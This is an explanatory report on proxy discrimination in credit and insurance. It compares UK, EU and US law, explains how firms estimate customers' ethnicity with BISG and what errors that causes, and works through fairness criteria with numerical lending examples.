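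The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) says that, under the Duty, a firm should not use AI in a way that embeds or amplifies bias and so produces worse outcomes for some groups, unless it can objectively justify the difference. This resembles the test in the Equality Act, but the Duty also protects vulnerable customers who share no protected characteristic.

The Duty also covers rejected applicants, because the FCA's (2026) rules include prospective customers in the definition of a retail customer. The FCA judges a firm by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm carrying on the same activity with the same product, taking account of its customers' needs. The Duty does not oblige a lender to approve everyone, and a high price for a high risk can be fair value. But a lender that has never compared outcomes across groups would struggle to show that it had been prudent.

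Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty itself. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves individual disputes, and the FCA can investigate and fine the firm. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a firm using AI runs the greatest risk of enforcement when outcomes unfairly disadvantage certain groups, when it cannot explain outcomes to customers or supervisors, or when consumers systematically get poor results.

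### The Mills Review and the October 2026 paper

The FCA has decided against writing separate rules for AI. It tested that policy in a review of how retail finance might change by 2030, led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, draws on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and predicts that firms and customers will both hand more decisions to AI. One in five British adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them. The review's seven recommendations include monitoring the move to autonomous systems and adapting the rules to it.

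According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review considers the present framework a strong foundation but expects growing pressure on the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports that both will remain unchanged, although the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. A lender that must justify a disparity today will therefore have to justify it in the same way if an AI agent makes the decision.

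Firms had complained that they did not know how general rules applied to new technology. Early in 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from supervision, meetings with industry, and schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's help.

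The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), describes three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to list every use they make of AI, compare each with the FCA's examples, and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Latham & Watkins also expects closer supervision, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* predict enforcement over failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 firms.

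*FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA paper warns of firms depending too heavily on AI suppliers. This matters for proxy bias because a lender that buys a score may not know its inputs. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, reads the paper as stressing controls where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. That description covers a loan refusal but not a tool that summarises meetings.

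The paper applies existing rules instead of adding new ones, so the FCA's earlier positions still matter. Law firms' accounts from before October give the following picture of what it expects on the points that concern proxy bias:

- **Proxies.** FCA research, as the law firm CMS describes it, covers proxies for vulnerability as well as for demographic characteristics. The problem can enter when a firm first frames the task, before it has collected any data.
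- **Testing.** A statistical check is not enough. Wiles (2024), in *FCA conducts literature review on bias in supervised machine learning*, notes that the FCA's researchers want technical methods supplemented by human review and attention to context.
- **Accessibility.** Vulnerable and less digitally literate customers should not lose out, either through the system's decisions or because they cannot use it, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*.
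- **Explanation.** WilmerHale reports the FCA's view that a model's opacity does not excuse a breach.

None of this gives firms a numerical target. The FCA has not said, for example, that a gap of five percentage points is acceptable but ten is not, so each firm has to choose its own limits and defend them. This lets firms use judgement about real differences in risk, but it also means that careless firms, as well as cautious ones, can believe that they comply.

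### Britain's new rules on automated decisions

Data protection law also gives individual applicants rights. Under the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, a firm could fully automate a significant decision only in limited circumstances, such as when the decision was necessary for a contract or the customer had given explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. GLACIS (2026), which sells AI compliance services, dates the change to 5 February 2026.

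Firms can now automate most significant decisions on a wider range of legal grounds, provided they tell the customer about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as wholly automated if no person had a meaningful part in it, so the rules still apply to a lender whose clerk approves every refusal without reading it. Stricter limits still apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as ethnicity or health.

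Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* says that a firm must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks, when its use of AI is likely to endanger people's rights. The assessment gives investigators a dated record of what the firm knew before launch. Safeguards such as the right to contest a decision do less to reveal proxy bias, because someone contesting a refusal sees only her own case.

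### The European Union: equality law first, the AI Act later

European equality law has the same basic structure as Britain's, which grew partly out of it. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct and indirect discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in access to goods and services, and a 2004 directive does the same for sex.

The EU's Court of Justice has considered a case in which neighbourhood served as a proxy for ethnicity. In a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company placed meters on poles at a height of six to seven metres, where residents could not read them. Elsewhere it placed them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it was preventing tampering. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, complained that she suffered from the policy too.

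In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the EU Court of Justice allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to rely on the Race Equality Directive against an electricity company that had placed meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The court said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with ethnicity. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, unless the company had no less harmful way to protect its network and the harm to residents was not excessive. The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges. A lender that refuses a whole district should expect the same questions about its reasons and alternatives, which any resident could raise.

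#### What *Test-Achats* did and did not forbid

EU law treats factors that correlate with sex differently from sex itself. The 2004 directive originally let countries allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged that exception.

The Court of Justice struck down the exception in 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that the directive aimed at equal treatment and assumed that men and women were in comparable situations, so an exception with no end date contradicted the directive's purpose.

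The judgment bars insurers from using sex to set an individual's premium or benefits, but it still allows some variables that correlate with sex. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the judgment, insurers may use such a variable if it is a risk factor in its own right, as engine size is. An insurer therefore needs evidence that the variable is linked to claims among drivers of the same sex.

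#### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how organisations build and run AI systems, but does not define unlawful discrimination. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), set prices for life and health insurance, or decide on essential public benefits.

A company that develops a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must represent the people the system will affect, and reflect the place and circumstances in which customers will use it. The developer must also tell buyers how the system performs for specific groups. Before using a credit-scoring system, a bank must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights, identify which groups it could harm, and set out what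 the bank will do if that happens. Article 4a covers the use of sensitive data to detect bias, so it affects how a firm can carry out the tests.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Equality law still applies in the meantime, so a lender that discriminates through a proxy is still liable. The delay postpones the obligation to look for such discrimination and document the search. The documentation may be the most important part for a customer who cannot see inside the model.

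Two other laws fill some of the gap. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026, forbids discrimination in granting consumer credit on any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and disability. Lenders may still offer different terms if objective criteria justify them.

The EU's GDPR also restricts wholly automated decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), which concerned a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That ruling would make SafeRent's defence harder to sustain.

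### The United States after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and marital status. For decades its implementing rules, Regulation B, also recognised disparate impact, which they called the "effects test". If a neutral policy had a disproportionate effect, the lender had to show that the policy met a legitimate business need and that less discriminatory means could not reasonably meet that need.

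The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has removed that test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the agency published its final rule on 22 April 2026, largely unchanged from its November 2025 proposal. The rule took effect on 21 July.

#### The agency's argument and the reply

The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of ECOA, which makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race or another listed characteristic. The employment laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims also prohibit practices that "otherwise adversely affect" people. The agency argues that because ECOA has no such words, Congress meant it to cover only intentional discrimination. It also argues that the threat of liability for statistical disparities pushes lenders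 to take race into account, which ECOA forbids. The rule follows an April 2025 order in which the president told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever they legally could.

Opponents of the change, including consumer and civil rights groups, point to ECOA's history. When Congress extended the Act to race in 1976, committee reports said that courts should apply the effects test from employment law, and regulators wrote that into Regulation B soon afterwards. The opponents also have a textual argument based on *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, whose section on home loans, like ECOA, contains no phrase about adverse effects.

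The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers effects, and both readings are defensible. Since the Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so an applicant can still argue in court that ECOA covers effects. Even if she wins that argument, she has little chance of compensation, because ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, including when a court later finds the rule invalid.

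#### Proxies under the new rule

Cooley reports that, under a new official comment, ECOA still prohibits neutral criteria that are proxies for protected characteristics if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of those characteristics. For example, a lender that used postcodes in order to avoid Black applicants would still break the law.

Proxy bias usually involves no such intention. British and European law would still require a justification for it, but the CFPB's rule would not. The rule also gives lenders that are worried about lawsuits some reason not to test for proxy bias. Under the effects test, a record of checking for disparities and alternatives was part of a lender's defence. Now a report showing that area is predictive only because it correlates with race could help a plaintiff argue that the lender kept the variable on purpose.

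To find intentional discrimination in constitutional cases, however, the Supreme Court requires proof that a decision-maker acted because of the harm to a group, and not merely despite knowing about it. If courts read the CFPB's comment the same way, a lender that knew about a disparity and kept its model to reduce defaults would probably not be liable under ECOA.

The rule also limits what a lender can do about a disparity it finds. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special-purpose credit programmes, which are meant for people whom ordinary lending leaves out.

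#### What survives

The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and other loans for buying, building or repairing a home. Because the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that Act, no agency can abolish them by changing a regulation. Besides showing a statistical disparity, plaintiffs must prove that a particular policy caused it, which is difficult when a model combines hundreds of inputs.

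State law can cover other kinds of credit. The Massachusetts Attorney General's case against Earnest, for example, concerned student loans. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact regulations that extend to lending. A national lender may therefore still need disparate impact evidence for some of its customers, even where federal examiners have stopped asking for it.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including lending, and to carry out regular impact assessments. The legislature first delayed the law and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new statute drops the general duty of care and mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, give reasons for unfavourable ones, and let people correct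 their data and ask for human review. These rights help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they do little for an applicant whose postcode is correct but works as a proxy. She would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

### One refusal under three legal systems

Suppose the invented lender's group A is white and group B is an ethnic minority. A woman from group B who lives in the south applies online for an unsecured personal loan. The model gives her area a repayment rate of 82%, which is below the 85% threshold, so the system refuses her without staff seeing the application.

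In Britain, she would identify the use of area as the practice and cite the approval rates of 80% for A and 20% for B. The lender would then have to justify the practice, and it would fail, because area predicts nothing within either group in its own data. It would have a better case if the south's largest employer had closed, because 4 of the 7.6 points between the areas would then be real. A court could still ask why the lender did not check whether she had a job. The FCA could ask why the lender had missed a gap of 60 percentage points in its monitoring. She could separately demand that a person reconsider her application.

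The argument would be much the same in an EU country, under national law based on the Race Equality Directive. From December 2027, the authorities could also ask for the lender's assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights and the developer's examination of its data. A lender without those documents could be in breach of the AI Act even if it justified its use of area.

In the United States, the approval rates alone would not support the applicant's claim under the CFPB's reading of ECOA. She would need evidence that the lender intended to discriminate, such as messages in which staff discussed the ethnic make-up of the south, or a history of redrawing area boundaries to match it. Without it, she would have to rely on state law. The lender would still have to tell her the main reasons for the refusal, but "area" might be an accurate reason.

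Small changes to the facts alter the result:

| Change to the case | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan is a mortgage | Same duties | Same equality and AI Act duties | The Fair Housing Act allows a disparate impact claim |
| The product is car insurance | Equality Act and Consumer Duty still apply | Race Equality Directive applies, but not the AI Act's high-risk duties | ECOA does not cover the pricing of insurance; state insurance law does |
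| The disadvantaged group is older people | The exception for age in risk assessment may apply | The Consumer Credit Directive applies, but not the directives on race and sex | ECOA bars intentional discrimination, and a scoring model may not count being 62 or older against an applicant |
| A member of staff genuinely reviews the case | Safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply; equality law does | GDPR limits on automated decisions no longer apply; equality law does | No change under ECOA |

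In Britain and the EU, and in American mortgage cases, the argument begins with a comparison of approval rates by ethnicity. The lender in this example could not make this comparison from its own files because it never asked applicants their ethnicity.

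## Estimating customers' groups when the firm holds no records of them

The invented lender holds each applicant's name, age, sex and address. It can compare approval rates by sex and age, but not by ethnic group.

According to the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), American law generally bars car lenders and most other lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants their race or ethnicity. American health insurers and hospitals often lack this data for other reasons. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, mention the cost of collecting it and patients' fear that revealing their race will lead to discrimination.

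### Five ways to find out

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, surveys the options in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024). Five of them suit a firm that makes decisions about customers:

| Option | Accuracy | Coverage | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every customer | High | Only those who answer | Creates a lasting record | Moderate |
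| Survey a sample | High for those who reply | Few people from small groups | Creates a small record | Low to moderate |
| Link to another organisation's records through a trusted third party | As good as those records | Only people in both sets | The firm sees totals, not individuals | High |
| Use area statistics | Low for individuals | Almost everyone with an address | No label for any individual | Low |
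| Infer from names and addresses | Varies widely by group | Most people | Creates estimates customers don't know about | Low |

Asking customers their ethnicity gives the best measure, because they describe themselves. But applicants the lender refused have little reason to fill in another form. If they answer less often than approved applicants, the measured approval rates will be too high, perhaps by more in some groups than in others.

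Customers' answers about their group can also arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examines American health records in which patients' race was often missing at first. Because of these gaps, an early comparison of high blood pressure in Arkansas in 2018 would have misleadingly shown virtually no difference between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients. Filling the gaps with estimates from names and addresses did not reliably correct this.

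A survey is cheaper, but if 5% of customers belong to a group, 1,000 replies will include only about 50 of its members. A survey is still worth doing because the firm can use the replies to check estimates it makes by other means.

With linking, an organisation that already holds records of people's ethnicity matches those records to the firm's customers and returns only the approval rate for each group. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, lets the two organisations do this calculation without showing each other their records.

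The FCA's researchers used area statistics to study car insurance. These statistics can show that prices are higher in neighbourhoods with more minority residents, but not whether those residents pay more than their white neighbours.

### How Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding works

The standard way to infer ethnicity in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their neighbourhood. Health researchers developed it in the late 2000s, and the CFPB adopted it to check lenders. In 2013, BISG estimates supported a case over car loans that Ally Bank settled for $98 million. LinkedIn also uses BISG to test its systems, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026).

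The analyst follows four steps:

1. Tidy the surname and look it up in a census table, which gives the share of people with that name who belong to each racial or ethnic group.
2. Match the address to a small census area, or to a whole ZIP code (the American postcode) if the address is imprecise.
3. For each group, calculate what share of its national population lives in that area.
4. Multiply the two shares for each group, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

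As a formula, for a group *r*, surname *s* and area *g*:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)]

The sum runs over all the groups. Take someone called Smith. In the 2010 census about 71% of Smiths were white and 23% Black. Suppose this Smith lives in a neighbourhood of 1,000 people, 600 of them Black, in a country with rounded populations similar to those of the United States:

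| Group | Share of Smiths | Living in the neighbourhood | Living in the country | Neighbourhood's share, per million | Share of Smiths × neighbourhood's share | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 300 | 200 million | 1.5 | 1.07 | 23% |
| Black | 23% | 600 | 40 million | 15 | 3.45 | 75% |
| Other | 6% | 100 | 60 million | 1.7 | 0.10 | 2% |

The surname alone gives a 23% chance that this person is Black, the neighbourhood alone gives 60%, and the two together give 75%. Adding the surname raises the estimate from 60% because Black people make up 23% of people named Smith but only 13% of the country's population.

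The formula is correct only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same group, which is not quite true because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes an improvement by Greengard and Gelman, who use voter records to measure how surnames and places occur together.

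The census table that the CFPB used left out about 10% of the population because it included only surnames with at least 100 holders. The agency dropped those people from its analysis.

### How often the estimates are wrong

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked a version of BISG that also uses first names against 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race. They gave each voter a *hard label*, meaning the single most likely group. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but their counts show large differences between groups:

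| Voter's own answer | Share of the group labelled correctly | Share of people with this label who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 20% |

The study's method labeled almost a third of Black voters as white, largely because Black and white Americans share so many surnames. It used ZIP codes, and smaller areas would probably give better results.

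Hard labels lose information because someone with a 55% chance of being white counts the same as someone with a 99% chance. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that hard labels overstated the white share of Florida's voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead cut these errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points.

Newer variants mostly address gaps in the census table. One predicts the group for rare surnames from similar common ones. Chasalow et al. replace the table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The lists alone would mislead, because "Lee" is listed as an Asian name although most Lees in Florida are white or Black. The method therefore compares where the names occur with where each group lives.

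This version could be useful outside the United States, where official tables of surnames by ethnicity are rare. Chasalow and colleagues got accurate results for religious groups in Lebanon. A British lender could try combining such lists with census figures on ethnicity by neighbourhood, but it would first need to test the results on customers who had stated their ethnicity.

### What errors do to a measured gap

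Suppose a lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The groups are equal in size, and an analyst puts one person in five, at random, in the wrong group. The people labelled A are four-fifths A and one-fifth B, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. For the people labelled B, it is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%. The measured gap is therefore 12 points, while the true gap is 20.

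Labelling errors shrink the measured gap in proportion to the share of people under each label who belong to the other group. Here that share is 0.2 for both labels, so the measured gap is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true gap. An analyst who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap of 12 by 0.6, which gives 20.

Labelling errors hide more of the gap between groups when one group is small. If B makes up only 100 of 1,000 applicants and the error rate stays at one in five, the group labelled B will contain 80 members of B and 180 members of A. Its approval rate will be about 74%, against 79% for those labelled A, so the measured gap will be less than six points when the true gap is 20.

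Random errors in guessing customers' groups shrink the measured gap between those groups. But the errors are often not random, because the address that an analyst uses to guess someone's group may also affect the lender's decision. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that the measured gap can then be too large or too small.

The lender that approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south is an example of this. Four-fifths of northerners belong to A and four-fifths of southerners to B, so an analyst with only addresses would label all northerners A and all southerners B. The estimated approval rates would be 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 percentage points. The true gap is 60, because the analyst would have counted 100 approved members of B as A and 100 refused members of A as B.

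Chen and his co-authors propose counting people in fractions instead. Each northerner counts as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B. This gives approval rates of 80% and 20%, which are exactly right, because the lender treats everyone in an area alike. Fractions do badly, though, with a lender that treats the groups differently within each area:

| Lender | True gap | With hard labels | With fractions |
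|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on area alone | 60 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Approves 80% of A and 60% of B in both areas | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |

An investigator most wants to catch the lender in the bottom row, but using fractions understates that lender's gap by almost two-thirds. Averaging probabilities works well for counting how many people belong to a group but can work poorly for comparing how groups fare.

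Chen and colleagues guessed applicants' race from location in about 17 million American mortgage applications for which they knew the actual race. They overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants when they assigned each person to a single group, and understated them when they counted each person as a fraction of several groups. Labelling only people whose probability of belonging to a group was above 90% made the overstatement worse and left out 63% of applicants.

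Errors in estimating race and ethnicity also distorted the measured gaps in car insurance premiums in North Carolina. Xin and colleagues matched voters to the average premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. Random labelling errors at the observed rates would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but the gap between people labelled Black and people labelled white was $3.42. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the labels made the gap look smaller than it was.

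### Reporting a range

Kallus and his co-authors argue that a firm generally cannot determine a disparity between groups exactly from names and addresses, so any single figure depends on assumptions that the firm cannot confirm from the data. They recommend reporting the full range of values that fit the data.

The lender approves 80% of A and 60% of B everywhere, but the analyst knows only each region's approvals and group sizes. In the north, the lender approved 380 of 500 applicants, 400 of whom belong to A. Between 280 and 380 members of A therefore got loans, depending on how many of the 120 refusals went to A. In the south, it approved 320 of 500 applicants, 100 of whom belong to A, so between 0 and 100 members of A got loans. Across both regions, between 280 and 480 of the 500 members of A got loans, or 56% to 96%. The rest of the 700 loans went to B, so B's approval rate falls from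 84% to 44% as A's rises. The gap could be anything from 28 points in B's favour to 52 points in A's.

That range is too wide to show which group does worse. If names and addresses together identified the right group for 95% of people instead of 80%, the range would narrow to 8 to 28 points in A's favour, enough to establish that B is at a disadvantage. For the lender that decides on area alone, the range shrinks to a single value, 60 points, because everyone in the north got a loan and it doesn't matter which of them belonged to which group.

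An analyst can also narrow the range by adding an assumption. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025) assume that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Their method, BIRDiE, then produces a single corrected figure. They report that it reduced error by up to 84% in a test on party registration in North Carolina.

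The assumption is reasonable for a lender that does not use names, but it can fail. For example, "Asian" covers people of Chinese and Indian descent, who have different surnames and may have different incomes. A firm should therefore publish the range next to the corrected figure, state the assumption, and account separately for sampling error.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

European data protection law generally forbids firms from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not age or sex. The AI Act originally made an exception for detecting bias, but only for companies that develop high-risk systems, so a bank that bought its credit score from a developer could not use the exception.

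The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, replaced that exception with Article 4a. It covers developers of high-risk systems, organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of any other AI system. A car insurer can therefore rely on it even though car insurance pricing is not high-risk. The firm must meet six conditions:

- It cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
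- It limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- It restricts access to authorised people and documents that access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

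The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), reports that the Council and the Parliament both tightened it to "strictly necessary". Europe's data protection authorities had recommended the stricter test in January, according to the National Law Review.

Article 4a permits firms to use these data for testing but does not itself require them to. The ban on passing data to other parties also makes it hard to link records through a trusted third party, although secure multi-party computation might comply with the ban. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate exception that lets firms use such data to monitor equality of treatment, but not to make decisions about individuals.

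These rules also apply when a firm estimates ethnicity. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that an inferred ethnicity is sensitive data even when it is wrong. Names and addresses can also become sensitive data once a firm uses them to infer ethnicity. A firm that runs BISG on European customers should therefore expect to meet the same conditions as one that asks customers their ethnicity.

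### The privacy objection

Critics of collecting demographic data warn that a thief could steal a list of customers by ethnicity or religion, a government could demand it, or the firm could use it to discriminate. Bogen notes that misuse of such data has harmed vulnerable communities, and that careless collection can misrepresent people or expose them to more surveillance. Inference adds a further wrong, because the firm assigns an ethnicity to people who never agreed to state one.

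Supporters reply that without the data, the firm and its regulator cannot detect discrimination that customers may already be suffering. Leaving ethnicity off the file also protects customers less than it seems to, because anyone who obtains the names and addresses the firm still holds can use the same free software to guess their ethnicity.

The reply is convincing when a separate team runs the test on coded records, reports only group totals, and then deletes the individual estimates. It is much weaker when the firm keeps a permanent ethnicity field that sales staff can open. It is also weaker for very small groups, because their estimates are the least accurate and even group totals may identify someone. A voluntary survey is usually better for these groups, and it is essential for disability, which a firm cannot infer from a surname or postcode.

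## Measuring outcomes across customer groups

Once a lender knows or has estimated which group each customer belongs to, it can compare outcomes across groups. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. 800 applicants in group A and 600 in group B are creditworthy, meaning they would repay. The lender's model approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants in each group and 20% of the rest.

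| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants who get a loan | 720 of 800 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Other applicants who get a loan | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All applicants who get a loan | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 720 of 760 (94.7%) | 540 of 620 (87.1%) |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 80 of 240 (33.3%) | 60 of 380 (15.8%) |

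A campaigner, the lender and a refused applicant from group A could each make a different argument from accurate figures. The campaigner could object to the 14-point gap in approvals. The lender could reply that a creditworthy person has the same chance of a loan in either group. The refused applicant could complain that the lender takes more risk on group B, where 12.9% of borrowers default, compared with 5.3% in group A.

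The count should start with everyone who applied, including people whom an identity check stopped before the model scored them. Even then, it misses people who never applied. In their ACPR paper, Chhun and colleagues give the extreme case of an insurer that accepts only men as customers. They point out that such a firm could show perfectly equal prices for men and women, which would mean nothing in practice.

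### The three fairness criteria

Each complaint corresponds to a criterion researchers use. Here, *D* = 1 means the lender approves an applicant, *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay, and *G* is the applicant's group.

- **Equal approval rates** (independence, or demographic parity) requires P(*D* = 1 | *G*) to be the same for every group. Here it is 76% for A and 62% for B, so the model fails. The approval ratio, 62 ÷ 76 = 0.82, puts the same comparison in one number.
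- **Equal error rates** (separation) requires P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G*) and P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G*) to be the same for every group. They are 90% and 20% in both, so the model passes.
- **Equal predictive value** (sufficiency) requires P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G*) and P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 0, *G*) to be the same for every group. Approved applicants repay more often in A, and so would refused ones, so the model fails.

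### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict comes from the groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group that is creditworthy. Call the base rate *p*, the share of creditworthy applicants the lender approves *t*, and the share of other applicants it approves *f*. A group's approval rate is then

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*).

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the difference in approval rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*). In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the whole 14-point gap in approval rates. This gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, which would mean the model approves good and bad risks equally often and is useless for separating them.

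Predictive value follows from the same quantities. Among approved applicants, the odds of repaying are

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ *f*.

The odds are 4 × 4.5 = 18 to 1 for group A and 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75 to 1 for group B. Equal error rates give both groups the same multiplier, 4.5, so different base rates must produce different odds. The only useful exception is a model that never makes a mistake.

Equal approval rates and equal predictive value also conflict when base rates differ between groups. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused applicants, weighted by the share of applicants approved and refused. If the approval rates and both repayment rates match across groups, the base rates must match too.

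Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equivalent formula to settle an argument about COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly classed 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. The company behind the score replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value for both groups could not also have had equal error rates. Chouldechova also pointed out that if courts punish high-risk defendants more severely, Black defendants who would not reoffend get harsher sentences on average than white defendants who would not.

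Weaker versions of the criteria can coexist. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that a model can approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, and its approvals can be equally reliable, provided that it approves different shares of the bad risks. Suppose the lender still approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in each group, but now approves 80 of A's bad risks and 60 of B's. In both groups, 90% of borrowers then repay, but the lender has approved 40% of the bad risks in A and only 15% of those in B. When a firm reports that it meets two criteria, it is worth asking whether it tested the full criteria or only weaker versions.

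### What each criterion assumes

Lenders who choose equal approval rates usually believe that the groups differ because of historical inequalities, such as unequal access to work and education, and that lending decisions should not reflect that difference. Equal approval rates are the easiest criterion to check because the check requires only data on decisions, but a lender can meet the criterion by approving half of each group at random.

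Requiring equal approval rates across groups can force a lender to make wrong decisions even if it predicts repayment perfectly. In an example from Chhun and colleagues, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 in A and 50 in B are creditworthy. A bank that has to approve 60 from each group must refuse 20 creditworthy people in A and lend to 10 people in B who will default. Those 10 may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

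The equal error rates criterion allows for differences in risk between groups and compares how often the model makes mistakes in each group. It treats the recorded outcome as the truth, so it does not protect against a wrongly chosen target. It can also require a different threshold for each group. Two people with the same estimated risk would then get different decisions because of their group, which may be direct discrimination.

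Equal predictive value is based on treating the measured differences in risk as real and relevant. Under this criterion, approved applicants are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to, but creditworthy people in the group with the lower base rate are refused more often. In another version of the example, 95% of approved applicants repay in both groups, but the bank refuses 12 of the 50 creditworthy people in B (24%) and only 4 of the 80 in A (5%). Most lenders need to do little to meet the criterion, because a model trained purely for accuracy tends to produce scores that mean roughly the same in each group, as long as group membership can be inferred from its inputs.

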